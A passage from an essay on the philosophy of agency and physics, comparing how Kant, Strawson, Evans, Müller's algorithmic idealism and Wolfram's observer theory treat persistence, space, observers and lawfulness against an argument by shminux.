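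| Embedded Bayesian agents (Meulemans and colleagues) | Numbered steps | Actions and percepts in turn | As in joint AIXI, with similar agents as evidence about each other |

Joint prediction includes the agent's behaviour in the model, but it does not solve the problem of Lewis's gods, because a god who received his own actions and percepts as a labelled sequence would already know which god he was. Infra-Bayesian physicalism comes closer to a solution because its hypotheses can describe a world without mentioning the agent's point of view.

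It also assumes less about time than the table suggests. A history is a string of actions and observations, and one history comes before another if the second begins with the first. This order needs no clock, and Kosoy told Filan that the continuity of an agent's memories is logical, not physical. An agent that sleeps for a year and then continues the same string has a continuous history. The demon could therefore use such strings before it had derived time. But it would first have to know which events in the world count as symbols in the string, and the theory doesn't explain this because it takes the sets of actions and observations as given.

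## Two rival starting points: space and the observer

In Kosoy's theory, an ordered string of memories is enough for an agent to continue from one moment to the next. Immanuel Kant argued that such a string could not be enough, because people know themselves as lasting through time only by perceiving lasting things in space. In his view, an account of the self must therefore include space from the start. The physicist Markus Müller takes the opposite view and starts with the string, without assuming a world around it. Kant and Müller both reject the order of shminux's argument, which starts with a world, finds persistent structures in it and then adds space.

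### Kant's Refutation of Idealism

Kant added this argument to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. He was answering a doubt he traced to Descartes, who held that each of us is certain of our own mind but can only infer that anything exists outside it. Kant tried to show that the doubter already relies on outside things.

1. I know my own experiences in a time order. For example, I know that I heard a bell before I saw a bird.
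2. To determine this order I need something that persists, because I can recognise change only against something that stays.
3. My perceptions and memories cannot play this role. They come and go, and their order is the very thing I need to determine.
4. Introspection does not show me a lasting self either, only one state after another.
5. The persisting thing must therefore be something I perceive that is distinct from my own states, and I perceive such things in space.
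6. So I could not know the order of my own experiences unless I perceived things in space.

Kant's illustration is the sun, whose motion people notice by comparing it with objects on the earth that stay where they are.

Step 2 is open to question because memories may carry their own order, as the digits of a string do. A person would then need no clock to arrange them, just as someone could sort undated photographs by numbers on the back rather than by a church clock in the background. Kant could reply that the numbers are evidence only if something reliable wrote them. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a different objection, that arguments of this kind may show only that we must believe in lasting outside things, not that they exist.

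If the argument succeeds, it would rule out an agent that knows itself as persisting but does not perceive space. It would not restrict Laplace's demon, because it concerns how a subject identifies itself from inside, while shminux assumes only that an outside observer could pick us out. Kant also held that space is the form in which human minds perceive things, so he did not claim that a world without perceivers is spatial.

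### Strawson's world of sounds

The step from "distinct from my own states" to "in space" is quick. The philosopher P. F. Strawson examined it in *Individuals* (1959) by imagining a being whose only sense is hearing. Sounds differ in pitch, loudness and timbre, none of which is a place. Strawson asked whether this being could still think of sounds as existing when it does not hear them. People usually explain an unheard sound by saying that it is somewhere else, so the being would need a substitute for "somewhere else".

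Strawson proposed a master sound, which the listener hears constantly at the same loudness, like the whistle of a faulty radio. Only its pitch changes, and other sounds change with it. As the pitch rises, the tune heard at one level fades and another grows louder. If the pitch falls back, the first tune returns. The pitch therefore works like a position on a line.

This lets the listener re-identify a tune. Suppose a tune of ten different notes repeats at one level, and the listener hears notes 1 to 3, leaves for four beats and comes back. The next note will be note 8 if the tune carried on unheard, or note 4 if it paused. A random guess would be right one time in ten, so six correct predictions in a row would happen by luck once in a million tries. The listener can also count identical tunes at two levels as two tunes, just as Kant counted two drops of water that are exactly alike as two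 because they are in different places. Strawson concluded that the listener could have the concept of a sound that continues unheard, though nothing would force it to describe its experience that way.

Strawson was more doubtful that the listener could distinguish itself from what it hears. It might identify itself with the master sound, but that is one more sound it hears. He also considered letting the listener change the pitch at will, so that it could tell the changes it makes from those that just happen. Even then, the listener would have a position on the line without being one of the things located there. In his next chapter, Strawson argued that we can ascribe experiences to ourselves only if we can also ascribe them to others, whom we recognise by their bodies, but the sound world has nobody else in it.

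### Evans's reply

Gareth Evans answered Strawson in "Things Without the Mind" (1980), where he called the listener Hero. Evans agreed that anyone who thinks of things as existing unperceived needs a simple theory of perception, in which what they perceive depends on both what is there and where they are. He doubted that Hero's sounds could be the right kind of thing to exist unperceived.

Suppose Hero believes that a tune is playing at a level he has left. Evans asked what this belief could be about. It might be about the tune exactly as Hero hears it, but it makes little sense for a quality of experience to continue without any experience. Or the belief might be that Hero would hear the tune if he went back, but then something has to make that claim true. In our world, a vibrating string makes it true, because the string keeps vibrating when nobody listens. Hero's world contains only sounds,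 so the claim would have to be true without anything making it true.

Evans concluded that the idea of an independent world depends on properties that things have apart from their effects on our senses, such as shape, size and motion. We understand these properties through a theory of how bodies occupy space and push one another. Evans therefore requires more than Strawson, since he brings in matter as well as space, and shminux's argument introduces neither at the start.

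Evans may ask for more than the argument requires. Hero could suppose that each level has a hidden counter that advances by one at every beat and determines which note he would hear. This counter would make the statement about what he would hear true without needing a shape or size. But Hero would know only the counter's pattern of changes, which brings back Newman's objection that knowledge of pure structure is nearly empty. Evans's appeal to bodies answers this objection better only if we know more about shape and size than their structure.

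### Space or only an ordering

The master sound has one dimension and no shapes, and nothing in the example depends on how far apart two of its levels are. Hero needs several things to exist together, with only some of them affecting him at any one time. Which ones affect him must depend on a position that can change while the things continue to exist. Kant meant far more than this by space. The thought experiment supports the need for places, but not for the three-dimensional space of ordinary experience.

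A single sequence of states can contain evidence of places, even though it doesn't provide places by itself. Suppose there are 100 levels, each with its own repeating ten-note tune made from eight possible notes. Each note takes three bits to record, so a plain list of 100,000 heard notes takes 300,000 bits. A table of all the tunes takes only 3,000 bits, and if Hero also has a record of the master sound, a short rule can reproduce the whole list from the two. The shorter description includes the levels because they explain which note comes next. Hero could therefore start with an ordered sequence of experiences and arrive at places by compressing it.

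The minimal construction could take the same approach. Garrabrant's derived order already allows two variables where neither comes before the other, so things can coexist in it. The demon would still need a rule for which coexisting things affect an agent at each stage. An agent that re-identifies what it perceives needs places as well as stages, so "some ordering" is not enough.

### An observer without a world

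*Law without law* (Müller 2017, published in *Quantum* in 2020) applies this kind of compression to the entire external world. It starts from the question "What will I see next?" and makes three assumptions.

- An observer at any moment is a state, which a finite string of 0s and 1s can represent. The string includes everything stored in the observer, conscious or not. Most strings represent nothing like a person or an animal.
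- The next state adds one bit. After the string x, the chance of the bit a is P(a | x) = P(xa)/P(x), where P is the probability from Solomonoff prediction, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to one.
- The theory predicts only what holds for every choice of the universal computer that defines P, provided that the choice stays fixed.

Solomonoff prediction is normally a method for forecasting data from an unknown source. Müller uses the same formula as a law of nature that gives the chances of an observer's next state. These chances exist even for an insect that cannot form expectations, and they depend only on the observer's state, not on a world that contains the observer. "Next" refers only to the order of the observer's own states. The individual digits encoding a state have no fixed meaning, since swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves the predictions unchanged.

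For example, if an observer's string consists of n ones, the chance that the next bit is 0 is roughly 1/n for most values of n, up to a factor that depends on the computer.

### What Müller proves

Müller's main theorem, which has a short proof, concerns computable laws. These are rules that a program can use to calculate the chance of each next bit. Let μ be such a law and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

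1. Random coin tosses produce the program for μ with probability 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. The probability P(x) of any string x is therefore at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> times the probability that μ gives it.
2. By an older theorem about Solomonoff prediction, if the bits really come from μ, the predicted chances converge to those of μ with probability one.
3. By step 1, anything that has probability one under μ has probability at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> under P.
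4. So, with probability at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, the observer's actual chances converge to those of μ.

An observer for whom this happens can predict the next bits by imagining the program running. The program has many working parts besides the string it prints, and Müller interprets these parts as the external world. A short program starts in a simple state and usually becomes more complicated as it runs, which he compares to a universe that began with a Big Bang. Other computations can produce the same bits, so the observer's world has no unique description. K(μ) also has to include the length of the instructions for finding the observer's string among the program's parts, which is much like the length of a bridge hypothesis.

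The theorem gives a minimum probability that a simple, lawful world emerges, but it does not show that the probability is high. The minimum is one in 1,024 for a law that takes ten bits to state, and only about 10<sup>−301</sup> for a law of 1,000 bits. Because these are minimums, they do not by themselves prove that simpler laws are likelier. Müller writes that he does not know whether the chances converge to some computable law with total probability one.

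He also proves a more general but weaker result about any property of the string that a program can check and that the string can always keep. If every state so far has had the property, the chance that the next one has it approaches one. This applies even to rules such as "every bit is 1 until the billionth, and 0 after that". A rule that takes longer to state can have more exceptions before it holds reliably, so the simpler rule "every bit is 1" is usually more probable early on.

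Another theorem explains why observers seem to share a world. Suppose Alice's external world contains a growing record that she calls Bob. Her world's law gives the chances of what she will see happen to Bob, while the universal formula gives the chances of what Bob will experience. Müller proves that the two sets of chances converge as Bob's record grows without limit.

If Bob's state is much simpler than Alice's laws plus a description of Bob's place in her world, the chances can differ widely, and Alice may watch Bob do something that he almost certainly won't experience. Müller first called such figures probabilistic zombies and later changelings, although he does not think they lack consciousness. If the theory is right, switching off a closed computer simulation does not end its inhabitants' experiences, because their chances never depended on the machine. These consequences are hard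 to accept, but they follow from the assumption that an observer's state alone fixes its future.

### Counting Boltzmann brains

Müller imagines an observer, again called Bob, who remembers a life on a planet, in a universe with 10<sup>90</sup> Boltzmann brains that have exactly the same memories. He argues that Bob is the pattern that all of these brains represent, not any one of them, although simple counting suggests that Bob is almost certainly one of the brains. The question "Which one am I?" therefore has no answer. Bob can still ask whether his next experience will be of ordinary life on a planet or of sudden chaos, but the number of copies does not affect the chances.

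Müller argues that ordinary life is likelier by comparing ways a program could find Bob's memories in the universe. A program that follows Bob on the planet is fairly short and makes his memories probable. One that searches random fluctuations may also be short, but it would almost certainly not find those exact memories. One that searches the fluctuations for those memories specifically has to contain a description of them, which makes it long. This last comparison relies on the criterion for changelings, for which Müller gives intuitive reasons but no formal proof.

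In the debate with Müller, McQueen objected that Bob's state includes unconscious information. The state of an insect at the edge of a table may contain signs that it is about to fall, even if the insect isn't aware of them. A Boltzmann brain's state could similarly contain signs of the hot chaos around it, which would make chaos the predictable continuation. Müller replied that nearly all such fluctuations have surroundings unrelated to their state. This is the point behind his correlation test, and he applies it to the unconscious part of Bob's state as well. His answer is good for typical Boltzmann brains, but it leaves open what Bob should expect when he knows only part of his own state.

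### What Müller's later work adds

Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024, published in *Foundations of Physics* in 2026) separates the general idea from the bit-string model. The general version requires only a set of possible states and some universal method of induction to set the chances of moving between them. The bit-string model is preliminary and has a serious flaw, because no observer in it ever loses information about its earlier states. Müller calls this unrealistic and unmotivated, and is working on a version that allows forgetting. The flaw also matters for Kant's argument, because the bit-string model gives every observer a perfectly ordered past without explaining how the observer could know it.

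In a 2026 talk on the theory, subtitled *A first-person-first approach to physical reality*, Müller gives a further reason to start from the observer. Physicists usually predict what someone will see by locating the person in the world and calculating what happens there. Suppose scientists duplicate a sleeping woman, so that one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. A complete description of the experiment contains both copies, but it does not give her a probability of seeing blue. Müller's theory does give one, about one half if both continuations are equally compressible. Critics can answer that she has nothing left to be uncertain about once she knows that both copies will exist.

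McQueen and Müller debate what such a probability describes. McQueen poses a dilemma. If a self jumps from one state to the next, it enters one copy and leaves the other empty, and nobody could tell which copy is empty. If a self is only a bundle of states, nothing joins the states together, which was McQueen's earlier objection. Müller rejects both options. He treats all the copies as equally conscious and holds that the question "What will happen to me next?" needs no further analysis. He compares this with quantum theory, whose probabilities physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

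Both authors accept that the comparison has a limit. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and count the results together, but no outside observer can do this for what a duplicated person experiences. Both authors also agree that, to answer two objections, Müller still has to clarify what the chances mean and explain how observers should make predictions when they don't know their full state.

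### Wolfram's bounded observers

Stephen Wolfram's *Observer Theory* also derives laws from the nature of observers, but places them inside something larger, the ruliad, which is the combined result of all possible computations. An observer is a part of the ruliad that treats many different states as the same. A piston, for example, responds to the total push of many gas molecules, so very different arrangements of molecules produce the same pressure reading.

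Wolfram writes that the main laws of twentieth-century physics seem to follow from two features of human observers: we can do only a limited amount of computation, and we believe we persist in time.

- The second law of thermodynamics: we cannot calculate the path of every molecule, so the motion looks random to us.
- General relativity: space is a network of tiny elements that keeps changing, and we are so large in comparison that we notice only its average behaviour.
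- Quantum mechanics: the network can change in many ways at once, which gives many branching histories. We extend across many branches and treat them as a single history because we believe in a single, continuing self.

Jonathan Gorard's 2020 derivation of Einstein's equations in Wolfram's model assumes, among other things, that the network comes to resemble a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. The two features of observers do not guarantee this. Müller's theory has the opposite weakness. Its theorems have stated conditions and proofs, but they do not predict any particular law of physics.

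Wolfram's second feature, our belief that we are persistent, is also weaker than shminux's assumption that we really are. According to Wolfram, different elements of space make us up at each moment, and the laws follow from our belief that we stay the same. A Boltzmann brain could hold that belief for an instant, so Wolfram needs a further condition to exclude it. He suggests one by requiring an observer to have a rich internal process that handles more information than arrives from outside. He also thinks a mind without limits would have no coherent self, so Laplace's demon would not count as an observer like us.

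### Which assumptions each approach trades

| Starting point | What it assumes that shminux does not | What shminux assumes that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | A subject that knows its experiences in order and perceives things in space | An outside observer with a complete description |
| Strawson and Evans | A listener with experiences in time and a system of places; for Evans, also properties like those of matter | An outside observer with a complete description |
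| Müller | Discrete states, a next state for each of them, and universal induction as a law of nature | A world that contains the agent, and an observer outside it |
| Wolfram | The ruliad, limits on computation and a belief in one's own persistence | That we really persist |

shminux and Müller both get lawfulness from an assumption. shminux starts with a world that contains lasting agents and infers that the world is compressible. Müller doesn't assume a compressible world, but his formula gives compressible futures higher probability from the start. In his account an observer is not fundamentally located anywhere, which removes the problem of finding oneself in the world, but he also gives up the idea that an agent is literally part of the world it acts on.

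According to McQueen and Müller, the lawful appearance of our world is evidence for the theory they call Algorithmic Idealism. But shminux's argument would also lead us to expect this, since agents could not survive without regularities to use, so the evidence doesn't favour either approach. The two approaches differ about cases such as duplication, where even a complete record of what every copy reports would not settle what the original person should have expected.
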